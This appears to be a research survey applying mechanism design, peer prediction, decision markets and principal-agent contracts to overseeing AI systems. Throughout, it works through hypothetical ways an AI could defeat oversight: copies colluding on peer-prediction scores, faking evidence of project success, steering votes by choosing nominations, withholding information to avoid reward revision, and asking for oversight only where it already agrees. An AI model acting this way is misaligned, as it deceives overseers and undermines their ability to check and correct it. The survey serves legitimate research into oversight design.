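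Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honest reporting the strictly best strategy, whatever the final forecast, only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The market also has to divide each score by the probability of the action taken. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If every question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked are worth proportionally more, students have no reason to neglect any question.

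Suppose the company chooses the better-rated investment 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The honest trader now earns 2/9 on average, because the rare solar investments count 100 times as much. The dishonest trader loses 0.10 on average, because the lie about wind also counts 100 times as much in the 1% of cases when the company chooses wind.

Randomising has several drawbacks. The company makes the worse investment one time in a hundred, which does little harm here but could be unacceptable if one of the options were a dangerous experiment. Rewards also become erratic, which would make it hard to train an AI on them. The honest trader gets nothing 99% of the time, and otherwise wins or loses about 67. If the company cut the chance of the worse choice to one in a thousand, those amounts would rise to about 667. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision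 Markets* (2023) also warns of large worst-case losses for the decision-maker, and proposes scoring proxy forecasts instead. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that moves this risk to a third party.

The threat to take a bad action also has to be credible. If the company announces a 1% chance of taking the bad action but always backs out when the draw goes against its preferred investment, a trader who foresees this will lie and earn about 0.22, as before. Overseers will be most tempted to back out when the forecasts are most alarming. An agent that predicts this could discredit a good option by forecasting disaster, because no one would test the forecast.

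Forecasters who report simultaneously and in secret may not need a random decision. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that, under certain conditions, each forecaster's uncertainty about the others' reports can replace that randomness. But an AI may be able to predict those reports, especially if they come from copies of itself, and it would then know which action will be chosen.

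Chen and colleagues' other solution is to ask a single expert for a recommendation and pay according to the result. If the expert earns 1 when the investment makes a profit, the expected payment is 0.40 for recommending wind and 0.33 for recommending solar, so the company can follow the advice. With this method, the company doesn't get separate forecasts, and it has to assume that the expert has no other interest in the decision. Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), considered experts who do have such an interest, and proposed compensating them when the decision goes against it. An overseer would need to know the AI's preferences to set the right compensation. Huang and Shoham, in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, analysed a trader who wants only to raise the forecast and doesn't care about losing money. Because financial penalties don't deter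 such a trader, they proposed limiting how far the price can move at a time.

### Scoring answers against other answers

Peer prediction does without both an outcome and a judge's verdict. It scores each participant by how much its answer helps to predict what the others say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The participant whose answer the expert has just seen scores

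log P(other's answer | own answer) − log P(other's answer).

Suppose two AIs independently inspect a program that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time. They agree in 68% of cases. Each scores log₂(0.68/0.5) = 0.44 when they agree and log₂(0.32/0.5) = −0.64 when they don't, for an average of about 0.10. If one stays honest and the other always says "safe", the one that always says "safe" averages 0 or less, so neither gains by abandoning honesty while the other stays honest.

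They can gain by abandoning it together. The table gives each AI's average score, depending on whether the expert knows what they are doing.

| What both AIs do | Expert knows | Expert assumes honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Report the opposite of what they found | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always say "safe" | 0 | 0.44 |
| Answer by an irrelevant feature that half of all programs have | 1.00 | 0.44 |

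Always saying "safe" is the uninformative equilibrium. Once the expert knows the answer never varies, no report can improve the expert's predictions, so everyone scores zero. Qiu and colleagues' first theorem is that honesty is also an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives higher scores. The theorem assumes that everyone starts with the same probabilities and that each participant's report depends only on its own private answer. The second assumption fails in the last row because both AIs ignore their findings and use a feature they can both see.

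The right-hand column shows what the AIs gain by predicting the expert's reaction. At equilibrium, the expert is a player with correct beliefs, but a real expert may be a fixed model that keeps assuming the AIs are honest. In that case, even the uninformative strategy earns more than four times as much as telling the truth.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second step restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones less well than guessing would. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100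 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert cannot work out the answer alone and so depends more on what the participants say, which increases the difference between helpful and misleading answers.

The correlation between average peer prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. An overseer who could not check any answers would not know which of these cases applied.

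The training test also put limited pressure on the expert. It used a fixed set of answers that the models had already written, so the model being trained could not keep trying new answers to learn what the expert rewarded. Three of the four participants that produced those answers were honest. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants outscored honest ones whenever they made up at least half of the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a participant generally did better by being honest whatever the others did, but this measures the gain from changing one participant's behaviour while the rest stay the same, whereas training copies of one model together changes them all at once.

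Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that AI agents operate in markets with built-in logging, reputation scores and automatic halts. It cites unexpected collusion as a reason not to rely on market rules alone, and adds real-time monitoring, adversarial testing and independent human oversight.

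## Designing rewards and checks that assume less about reasoning

An overseer who cannot predict how an AI system will reason can look for rules that make the outcome depend less on that reasoning. Under some rules, honesty is the best choice even for a player who forecasts everyone else perfectly. Other rules only make the best choice easier to find, which helps people and weaker models but does not restrain an AI that reasons more deeply than the designer expected. Economists have studied both kinds of rules, mostly in auctions, votes and sales.

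### Choosing the rules of the game

Mechanism design looks for rules that will produce the outcome a designer wants. The desired outcome is a function f(t) of the players' types t, such as how much each of them values a resource, but each player's type is private. A mechanism gives each player a set of possible messages and fixes an outcome for every combination of messages. In a direct mechanism, players report their types and the designer applies f to the reports.

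The function f is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty is each player's best response when the others are honest. For a player whose true type is t, and for every false report r, this means

E[u(f(t, others' types))] ≥ E[u(f(r, others' types))],

where u is the player's payoff and E averages over what the player believes about the others' types.

By the revelation principle, if any mechanism produces f at a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the direct mechanism for f has an honest equilibrium. To see why, suppose the designer asks for the players' types and then plays their equilibrium strategies for them. If a player could gain by lying to the designer, that player could also have gained in the original game by acting as another type would, and the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Designers can therefore search only honest direct mechanisms without missing anything, as long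 as the players will be at equilibrium.

### Two auctions and a bidder who can predict

Suppose two AI agents bid for a block of computing time on behalf of different projects, and the overseer wants it to go to the project where it is worth more. The block's value to each project is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, and each agent knows only the value to its own project.

In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Suppose an agent values the time being auctioned at 60. Its bid affects whether it wins, but not what it pays. Bidding 70 instead would change the result only if the other bid were between 60 and 70, and the agent would then pay more than the time is worth to it. Bidding 50 would change the result only if the other bid were between 50 and 60, and the agent would then lose time it could have bought for less than 60. Bidding 60 is therefore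 a dominant strategy, and even an agent that knew the other bid in advance could do no better.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. An agent that bids 60 for something worth 60 gains nothing, so it has to bid less, and how much less depends on what the other agent will do. At equilibrium, each agent bids half its value. This agent bids 30, wins 60% of the time and gains 18 on average, the same as in the second-price auction.

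Suppose one agent can predict the other's exact bid, and the other keeps to its equilibrium strategy. In the first-price auction, the predictor bids just above the other whenever that is profitable. With a value of 60, it always wins, because the other agent never bids more than 50. It pays about 25 on average, so its average gain rises from 18 to 35. Averaged over all values, the predictor's gain rises from 16.7 to 29.2 and the other agent's falls from 16.7 to 8.3. In a quarter of auctions, the time goes to the project with the lower value for it.

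The first-price auction has a direct version, by the revelation principle, in which the agents report their values and the agent with the higher report wins and pays half of that report. Honest reporting is an equilibrium of this version, but an agent that foresees the other's report can exploit the auction in the same way.

The second-price auction protects against prediction at any depth of reasoning, but not against collusion. If both agents are copies of one model and one of them bids 0, the other pays nothing for the time. In addition, honest bidding is dominant only if nothing else depends on the bids. If the overseer uses this month's bids to set next month's minimum price, an agent that foresees this has a reason to bid less now.

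### The price of dominant strategies

Many problems have no good dominant-strategy rule. *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (Börgers and Li, 2018) describes one of the best-known limits, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem on voting. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only rules that give every voter a dominant strategy are dictatorships, in which one voter always decides.

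Suppose five AI reviewers each vote for one of three research plans. Two vote for A, two vote for B, and ties go to B. The fifth reviewer likes C best and B least. If it votes honestly for C, B wins the tie, but if it votes for A, A wins. A reviewer that can predict the other votes therefore does better by misreporting its favourite. A different way of counting votes might remove this opportunity but would create others. The theorem does not apply to the second-price auction because the designer knows in advance that every bidder prefers to pay less, which rules out most rankings of the outcomes.

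The second limit concerns trade. Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's value are each equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. If they traded whenever the value exceeded the cost, the average gain per meeting would be 16.7. If the buyer must pay exactly what the seller receives, and neither may lose by taking part, the only dominant-strategy rules are posted prices. The designer sets a price without using anything the traders know, and they trade if both accept it. At the best price, 50, they trade a quarter of the time, and the average gain per meeting is 12.5.

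In a double auction, the traders name prices simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least the seller's. The average gain at equilibrium is 14.1, so full protection against prediction means giving up about 11% of that gain.

### Rules that are easier to understand

People do not always find their dominant strategy. Bidding up to one's true value is the best plan in both a sealed-bid second-price auction and an ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder remains. But according to *Approximation Guarantee of OSP Mechanisms*, laboratory subjects misreport their values more often in the sealed-bid auction.

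*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) offers an explanation. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a player might first depart from it, the best possible outcome of departing is no better than the worst possible outcome of continuing. In the sealed-bid auction, a bidder who values the item at 60 might lose and gain nothing by bidding 60, but might gain 60 by bidding 50 if the other bid is 0. The honest bid is dominant, but not obviously so, because the bidder has to compare the two choices separately for each possible rival bid. In the ascending auction, staying until the price reaches 60 is obviously dominant, because the bidder gains nothing at worst, while leaving earlier certainly gains nothing and staying longer can't bring a gain.

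Li showed that a player with limited reasoning ability can recognise a strategy as dominant exactly when it is obviously dominant. Requiring obvious dominance protects the overseer from players who reason less deeply than the designer assumed, such as busy human reviewers. A deep reasoner would find the dominant strategy even without this requirement.

Under a second interpretation, which matters for deep reasoners too, Li's definition identifies the rules that a designer can carry out with only limited power to commit to them. In a sealed-bid auction, a dishonest auctioneer who sees a bid of 60 can invent a rival bid of 59, and a bidder who predicts this will bid less than 60. In an ascending auction, staying in until 60 remains the best plan even if some rival bidders are fake. Under rules like the ascending auction's, an AI that doubts whether the overseer will follow the announced rules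 therefore has less reason to depart from honest play.

### Rules that require only one forecast

Börgers and Li also relax the requirement of dominant strategies. They call a mechanism strategically simple if each player can find its best choice using only its beliefs about the others' preferences and its certainty that the others will not play dominated strategies. Players don't need to work out what the others believe about them. The double auction is not strategically simple, because a seller has to guess the buyer's bid, which depends on what the buyer believes about the seller's cost, and so on.

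A price cap passes the test. The designer sets a maximum price, the seller may lower it, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer has a dominant strategy, and the seller only has to estimate what the buyer might pay. If values and costs are evenly spread from 0 to 100, and the seller knows this, any cap from 50 to 100 gives an average gain of 12.5. If the designer misjudged the market and set a fixed price of 70 instead, the average gain would be 10.5.

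A seller who can outguess the buyer still profits, even though the buyer never has to outguess the seller. Under a cap of 70, a seller who knows only the spread of values leaves the buyer an average gain of 4.6. A seller who can predict the buyer's exact value charges that value, or 70 if the value is higher. Only the cap then protects the buyer, whose average gain falls to 3.2. More trades take place and the total gain rises to 16.2, but the seller takes all of the increase.

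Börgers and Li showed that, under fairly general conditions, every strategically simple mechanism has a "local dictatorship" structure, in which one player determines the outcome once the others' choices are restricted in certain ways. The other players can still influence the outcome. For example, one player can pick two options from a longer list, and the others can then choose between them by majority vote. Voting honestly is a dominant strategy for them because only two options are left.

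An overseer could let an AI nominate two plans and let people vote between them. The voters would not need to reason about the AI, but the AI could use its forecast of their votes to decide which plans to nominate. Suppose one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third majority prefers C to A. An AI that wants C can nominate C and A, and C will win. It can also get A by nominating A and B, or B by nominating B and C.

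Designers can look for rules that work whatever the players believe, instead of limiting the depth of those beliefs. In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris criticised the standard theory for assuming that players and designers share too much knowledge. They showed that in some settings, a rule that works for all possible beliefs about the others' types must make honesty an ex post equilibrium, so that no honest player would regret its report after learning the others' types. This holds if the designer wants a single outcome for each combination of types or can set payments freely, but it can fail if payments have to balance.

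This protects the overseer from an AI that knows more about the other players than the designer expected. It excludes the half-price rule in the computing auction, for instance. If each player's payoff depends only on its own type, honesty in a direct mechanism of this kind is also a dominant strategy. The guarantee is weaker when payoffs depend on what others know. For example, if two AI reviewers each hold part of the evidence about a plan, one reviewer's mistaken or false report could make honesty a bad choice for the other.

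### What a designer gains by assuming limited reasoning

De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2019), in *Level-k Mechanism Design*, found that a designer who wants a single outcome for each combination of types can achieve little more with shallow reasoners than equilibrium theory allows. This is true even though shallow reasoners overlook some profitable lies. They require a mechanism to produce the desired outcomes, f, whatever mixture of reasoning depths the players have, from level 1 up to some maximum of at least level 2. Their main theorem states that any f that a mechanism can produce in this sense is Bayesian incentive compatible, and that honesty is strictly better than any false report that would change the outcome for some types of the other players. The theorem applies whatever level-0 players do, even if the designer could choose their behaviour.

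In the proof, a level-2 player expects the others to be at level 1. Since the mechanism has to work for that mixture of levels, the player expects to get what f prescribes for its true type. If it acted as a level-2 player of another type would, it would get what f prescribes for that type. Its own strategy is a best response, so it cannot prefer the other type's outcome, as incentive compatibility requires. De Clippel and colleagues also proved the converse for direct mechanisms in which level-0 players tell the truth.

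Designers who want a single outcome cannot exploit an AI's limited depth of reasoning unless they know how deeply every player reasons. But incentive compatibility is not enough when an agent can predict others. The half-price rule is incentive compatible, yet it fails when one agent foresees the other's report.

The revelation principle also fails for level-k players, because level-1 players respond to what a naive player would do with the available messages, so changing the messages changes their beliefs. According to Crawford (2021), in *Efficient mechanisms for level-k bilateral trading*, this means that considering only direct mechanisms in which players report honestly may exclude better rules.

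In the double auction, suppose naive traders name any price from 0 to 100 with equal probability. A level-1 buyer bids two thirds of its value, and a level-1 seller asks for two thirds of its cost plus 33.3, so they trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 50. Level-2 traders expect these tough offers and make softer ones, so they usually trade when the gap between value and cost is at least 17. Equilibrium traders need a gap of at least 25. A direct version of the auction asks the buyer for its value and the seller for its cost, then applies the equilibrium rule to their reports. Because naive reports and true values are both evenly spread, traders at every level above 0 report honestly in this version.

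| Rule | Traders | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction | Both at level 1 | 8.3 |
| Double auction | One at level 1, one at level 2 | 12.3 |
| Double auction | Both at level 2 | 15.3 |
| Double auction | At equilibrium | 14.1 |
| Direct version | Any levels above 0 | 14.1 |
| Posted price of 50 | Any who accept profitable prices | 12.5 |

The direct version helps level-1 pairs and hurts level-2 pairs, although the two rules are equivalent in equilibrium theory. The direct version works well at every level here because values happen to be spread in the same way as naive reports. More generally, Crawford found that a designer who cannot observe the traders' levels, and requires honest reports from all of them, has to use a posted price, possibly drawn at random. Uncertainty about how players reason is therefore a reason to choose rules that give them dominant strategies. A designer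 who does know the traders' levels can write rules that exploit their mistaken beliefs. An overseer is unlikely to have this advantage over a predictive agent, which may understand the overseer's reasoning better than the overseer does.

Designers can achieve more with shallow reasoners if they accept several possible outcomes. *Mechanism design with level-k types* (Kneeland, 2017) gives an example in which a seller's cost is 2 or 6 and a buyer's value is 3 or 7, with all combinations equally likely. The designer wants them to trade whenever the value exceeds the cost, at any price that leaves neither with a loss. To encourage honesty, low-value buyers should pay 3 and high-cost sellers should receive 6, so the only price left to set is p, which a high-value buyer pays a low-cost seller. This buyer gains (7 − p)/2 + 1/2 on average by being honest and 2 by claiming a value of 3, so honesty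 is worthwhile only if p is at most 4. The same comparison for the low-cost seller requires p to be at least 5, so no price works at equilibrium.

Kneeland proved that a designer can avoid this conflict when the players are level-k, because their beliefs about whom they will meet are incompatible. For instance, the rules could set p at 4 when a level-2 buyer meets a level-1 seller, and at 5 when a level-1 buyer meets a level-2 seller. Level-2 players expect to meet level-1 players, so a level-2 buyer expects a price of 4 and a level-2 seller expects 5, which makes honesty worthwhile for both.

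This stops working if one of them predicts correctly. Suppose two level-2 players meet and the price is 4.5. A high-value buyer who foresees this gains 1.75 on average by being honest and 2 by claiming a value of 3, so it lies, which prevents worthwhile trades with high-cost sellers. Rubbini also found exceptions for single-outcome rules, such as cursed equilibrium, in which players may fail to notice that they would gain by lying, but designs that depend on such oversights work only while players keep making them.

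One clear benefit of giving up equilibrium is that it becomes easier to design rules that still work if the designer's model is slightly wrong. De Clippel and colleagues studied this requirement in *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design* (2021). It is very demanding at equilibrium, but adds almost no further restrictions when the players are level-k.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (October 2025) apply game design directly to an AI agent as it works. At each step of their Oversight Game, a fixed pretrained policy proposes an action. The AI chooses to "play", which carries out the action, or to "ask", and at the same time the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead, so the human cannot stop an AI that does not ask.

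Their main theorem assumes a Markov potential game, in which the players' total future payoffs have the form

V(AI) = Φ + U(AI) and V(human) = Φ + U(human).

The shared part Φ depends on both players' policies. The AI's private part, U(AI), depends only on the human's policy, and the human's private part depends only on the AI's policy. The theorem also requires that the human's private part does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing, so any benefit to the human from being asked must come through the shared part.

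Suppose the AI gains by playing instead of asking in some situation, while the human's policy stays the same. The AI's private part then stays the same too, so the whole gain comes from Φ. The human receives the same increase in Φ and loses nothing in their own private part, so giving the AI more autonomy does not harm them.

This holds whatever policy the human follows, so it covers careless humans and AI systems that predict them perfectly. But it only compares playing with asking. In Overman and Bayati's first test, a simulated agent crosses a grid with patches of lava. Both players lose 50 if it enters lava, 0.1 if the AI asks and 0.1 if the human oversees. If the human oversees with probability q when the agent is about to enter lava, asking prevents an average loss of 50q, so the AI asks if q is above 0.2%. If the human always trusts, the AI stops asking. This leaves the human no worse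 off, because the agent would have entered the lava even if the AI had asked.

If the AI never asks, the human gains nothing by overseeing, so it is also an equilibrium for the AI to always play and the human to always trust, even where this leads into lava. A second theorem shows that, when both players have identical rewards and some safe pair of policies exists, neither player can improve on the safe pair with the least oversight by changing their own policy, unless the change makes the pair unsafe. The theorem does not show that training will find this pair, and the general convergence result for potential games allows training to stop at the unsafe equilibrium.

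In the experiments, training did find good policies. The agent learned to avoid the lava completely. In a second test, two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned the roles of AI and human on simulated office and household tasks. The AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the "human" oversaw at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

Neither test included a real person, who might not follow the policy the AI had learned to expect. In one simulated task, the AI gives party guests access to a house through a smart lock. Proceeding without checking the guest list has an 80% chance of causing a mistake, with a loss of 40. If a real overseer approved half of the AI's requests without looking, the expected loss at this step would rise from 0 to 16, even though the AI asked every time.

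The theorem also depends on the AI's reward. The simplest way to meet its conditions is to give both players the same reward. Overman and Bayati describe another version in which the human can correct the AI only by shutting it down, but it requires the human to value each proposed action, including its consequences, at least as much as the AI does. This excludes the case that should worry an overseer most, in which an action benefits the AI but harms the human.

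The guarantee also allows for small differences between the players' rewards. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI gains by playing instead of asking, where γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before it. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, which is the penalty for asking once in the lava test, the limit is 40, nearly as large as the penalty for entering lava. The guarantee therefore covers an AI of any reasoning depth, but only if its rewards are very close to the human's.

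### Misjudging how a person teaches

Sometimes the overseer cannot write down the right reward. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning models this as a game in which a person and an AI have the same payoffs, but only the person knows what they are. The AI has to infer them from the person's behaviour, and what it infers depends on how much reasoning it attributes to the person.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared two assumptions about the person whose goal an AI is learning. A literal person simply pursues the goal, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach the AI what the goal is. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that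 it is allowed.

Suppose the robot starts with a 50% belief that the grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. If the robot assumes the person is literal, it lowers its belief to one third. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it lowers its belief to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is pedagogic is certain of something it has little evidence for, and has no reason to check. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is literal is only less sure than it could be.

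Milli and Dragan proved that the first mistake is never the better one in any game with shared payoffs. Let H0 be the literal person and R0 the robot's best response to that person. H1 is a pedagogic person who does at least as well with R0 as H0 does, and R1 is the robot's best response to H1. The shared payoffs U then satisfy

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

The first and third inequalities hold because each robot is a best response to the person it was designed for. The second holds because H1 improves on H0 when paired with R0. The same argument applies at any higher level of reasoning, so underestimating the person's depth by one level is never worse than overestimating it by one. The result assumes shared payoffs, so it offers no protection against an AI with different goals.

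They tested this on data from 60 people who had moved through small grids where some tile colours were safe and others lost them points. Half of the instructions asked people just to score points, and half said that a learner would also see their route and that they would get the learner's points as a bonus. The robots had to work out from each route which colours were safe. As predicted, treating literal people as teachers gave significantly worse results than treating teachers as literal. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, though that difference could be due to chance.

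One reason is that some people did not teach as the pedagogic model predicted. It fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal robot, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

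Giving the robot a model that better predicted the teachers' actions did not help. Milli and Dragan explain this with nine observations of people who have one of two goals. One model makes the observed actions four times as probable as another does, but inferring the goals with it gives the correct set a probability of only 12.5%, compared with 14.8% for the other model. The first model makes one ambiguous action equally likely under both goals, although the action more often came from people with one of them. An AI can therefore become better at predicting what an overseer will do but worse at inferring what the overseer wants.

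## Writing contracts for an agent that predicts their enforcement

Under any contract with an AI, someone has to judge whether the AI has met the terms, and someone has to pay. A predictive agent will act on its forecast of how it will be judged and whether payment will be made, even if that forecast differs from the contract's terms.

### Paying for results when effort is hidden

Economists use the principal-agent model to study contracts. A principal, here the overseer, offers a contract. An agent, here the AI, accepts or refuses it and then chooses an action. The overseer cannot see the action, only a result that also depends on luck. This creates an incentive problem known as moral hazard. Harris and Raviv (1979) gave an early account of it, with examples such as owners and managers, or insurers and the people they insure.

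The contract has to meet two conditions. The participation constraint requires that accepting the contract be worth at least as much to the agent as its best alternative. The incentive constraint requires that the intended action be worth at least as much to the agent as any other action it could take.

Suppose a project succeeds 40% of the time without effort from the AI and 80% of the time with it, and effort lowers the AI's payoff by 1. A success is worth 20 to the overseer, who pays a bonus of b for it and nothing for a failure. The AI's average payoff is 0.8b − 1 with effort and 0.4b without. The incentive constraint is therefore 0.4b ≥ 1, so a bonus of 2.5 suffices, or slightly more to break the tie. At 2.5, the AI's average payoff is 1, which meets the participation constraint if its best alternative is worth no more than that. The overseer gains 14 on average, compared with 8 with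 no bonus and no effort.

The AI now gets a third action, which costs 0.5. This action leaves the project's real chance of success at 40% but makes the overseer believe the project succeeded 90% of the time.

| Bonus | AI's gain from effort | AI's gain from faking | Overseer's gain from effort | Overseer's gain from faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 14 | 5.75 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 3.5 |

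With a bonus of b, faking leaves the agent better off than effort by 0.1b + 0.5, so a larger bonus widens the gap. A bonus of 1 or less stops the faking but is too small to pay for effort. No bonus gets the work done, so the overseer does best by paying nothing and accepting an average of 8.

The result depends on how well the AI can forecast what the overseer will believe. If faking convinces the overseer with probability q, the AI prefers effort when q is below 0.8 − 0.5/b, where b is the bonus. At a bonus of 2.5 the limit is 60%, so an AI that could fool the overseer only half the time would do the work. Raising the bonus to 5 moves the limit to 70%, but no bonus raises it to 80%. If the AI can fool the overseer more than 80% of the time, a larger bonus makes faking more attractive.

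### Weaker incentives for work that is hard to measure

A contract can also fail without deception, because the agent neglects what the contract does not measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers might respond by spending less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not cover.

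In their model, the agent divides its effort among several tasks and receives a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. Suppose the principal can measure the first of two tasks perfectly and the second not at all. The best rate for the first is then

α = B₁ − B₂ × s,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task, and s is the amount of effort the agent withdraws from the second for each unit it adds to the first. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and s is one half, the best rate is 6. If B₂ is 20, the best rate is zero, and above that the principal should penalise the measured task. When measurement is noisy and the agent dislikes risk, the best rate moves closer to zero.

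Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that a flat fee with no bonus can be best even if the agent does not mind risk. Their proof assumes that the unmeasured task is essential, that the agent cares only about its total effort, and that it will do some work without extra pay. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all effort away from the unmeasured one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this result to self-driving cars in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Designers can easily reward speed but have trouble rewarding cooperation with other drivers, so they may need to reward speed less than they could.

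In the example of the faked project, a flat fee stops the AI from faking, but this AI does no unpaid work, so the project still succeeds only 40% of the time. A more useful remedy here, also from Holmstrom and Milgrom, is to restrict the agent's other activities instead of paying more for the desired one. They point out that such restrictions matter most when performance is hard to measure. If the overseer keeps the AI away from the evidence, for instance by having a separate system run the tests and report the results, the AI can no longer fake success and the bonus of 2.5 works again. However, the overseer can only forbid actions it knows about.

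### Sharing the output when the agent's options are unknown

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) considers a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but suspects there are others. The principal judges each contract by its worst result over everything the agent might be able to do. Carroll proves that the best contract by this standard is linear, meaning it pays the agent a fixed share of the output.

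The reasoning behind the guarantee is short. Suppose the agent receives a third of the output and could gain 400 on average from an action the principal knows about. If it chooses some unknown action instead, it must expect to gain at least 400 from that too, so its average pay is at least 400. The principal receives two thirds of the output, twice the agent's pay, and so gains at least 800. In general, if the agent's share is α and its best known action gains it V, the principal is sure of at least

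V × (1 − α)/α.

In the project example there are only two outcomes, so a bonus for success is already a share of the output. If the overseer knows only that the AI can make an effort or not, a 25% share, which is a bonus of 5, gives the best guarantee. The AI can gain 3 by making the effort, so the overseer should be sure of at least 9, but the AI fakes and the overseer gets 3.5.

The guarantee fails because it assumes that the principal observes the real output. Carroll's theorem covers every unknown way of producing output, including ways that produce very little, but the AI here has an unknown way of making the overseer believe it produced output. The overseer also doubled the bonus to guard against unknown ways of producing output, which made faked output more expensive. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that choosing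 the share at random can improve the guarantee, in some cases by an arbitrarily large amount, and that the principal doesn't need to commit to the random choice. However, a randomly chosen share would still pay the AI for faked output.

The textbook solution to hidden action is to sell the project to the agent. Suppose the AI paid a lump sum in advance and kept the 20 from each success. Before subtracting that sum, it would gain 15 from effort, 8 from doing nothing and 7.5 from faking, which would not help because the AI would only be deceiving itself. This works only if the AI values the project's real success. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare selling the firm to giving a robot the true human utility function, which nobody knows how to write down.

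### What a contract leaves out

A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that people rarely manage to write one because they cannot foresee every situation, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify everything that matters. They argue that reward functions for AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons, and that designers should therefore expect and plan for misspecified rewards even when the engineering is careful.

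Their main example is a worker who agrees to carry boxes across a room. The contract does not mention vases, but when a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it. Courts, employers and neighbours would all treat breaking it as wrong, so the contract has an implied term against it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Adding a rule about vases, or about leaving things undisturbed, would not be enough, because the boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to those patients. The worker predicts whether the community would punish breaking the vase, walks around it if so, and "plows on through otherwise".

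A predictive agent's behavior depends heavily on whether it forecasts the community's judgment or the actual punishment. Suppose the AI loses 2 by walking around the vase, a court would award damages of 50 for breaking it, and there is a 3% chance that anyone finds out who broke it. The expected punishment is 1.5, so an AI deterred only by punishment breaks the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose something closer to a conscience, in which the AI assigns a loss to any action it predicts people would judge wrongful. If that loss is 50 whether or not anyone finds out, the AI walks around the vase.

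Under this proposal, better prediction makes the AI safer because it understands more of the unwritten terms. But the loss has to be part of the AI's objective, and a contract cannot put it there. The designer also has to choose whose judgment the AI should predict. An AI trained on the verdicts of people who saw only the evidence it showed them will learn which accidents it can explain away.

Designers often leave gaps in an AI's rewards deliberately and expect to revise the rewards later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that an AI that foresees a revision may withhold information to preserve its current rewards. They also suggest that an AI's willingness to ask for human input could signal its alignment, since a misaligned AI loses more from being corrected. But they note that counting requests is a weak test, because the AI could ask often where it already agrees with people and act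 alone where it does not.

### When one side learns the other's habits

Over a long relationship, either side can exploit how the other learns. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus et al., 2024) studies an agent who favours whichever action has the best total payoff so far. In its example, a success is worth 1 to the principal. The agent can do nothing, make a moderate effort that costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, or make a full effort that costs 1/2 and always succeeds. The best fixed contract earns the principal 1/3 per round.

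A principal who understands the agent's learning rule can do better by paying slightly more than 2/3 per success for the first half of the rounds and nothing after. The agent makes a full effort in the first half. When the payments stop, moderate effort still has a good record, so the agent keeps making it without pay until the last round. The principal averages 5/12 per round, a quarter more than before, and the agent's total gain is about zero.

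Guruganesh and colleagues proved that a contract of this shape is optimal against such learners whenever the principal pays a share of the output. In some settings, both sides gain more than under the best fixed contract. The principal cannot exploit agents this way if they meet a stricter standard of learning, no swap regret. The principal's advantage also shrinks if the length of the relationship is uncertain, because the strategy depends on stopping the payments at the right time.

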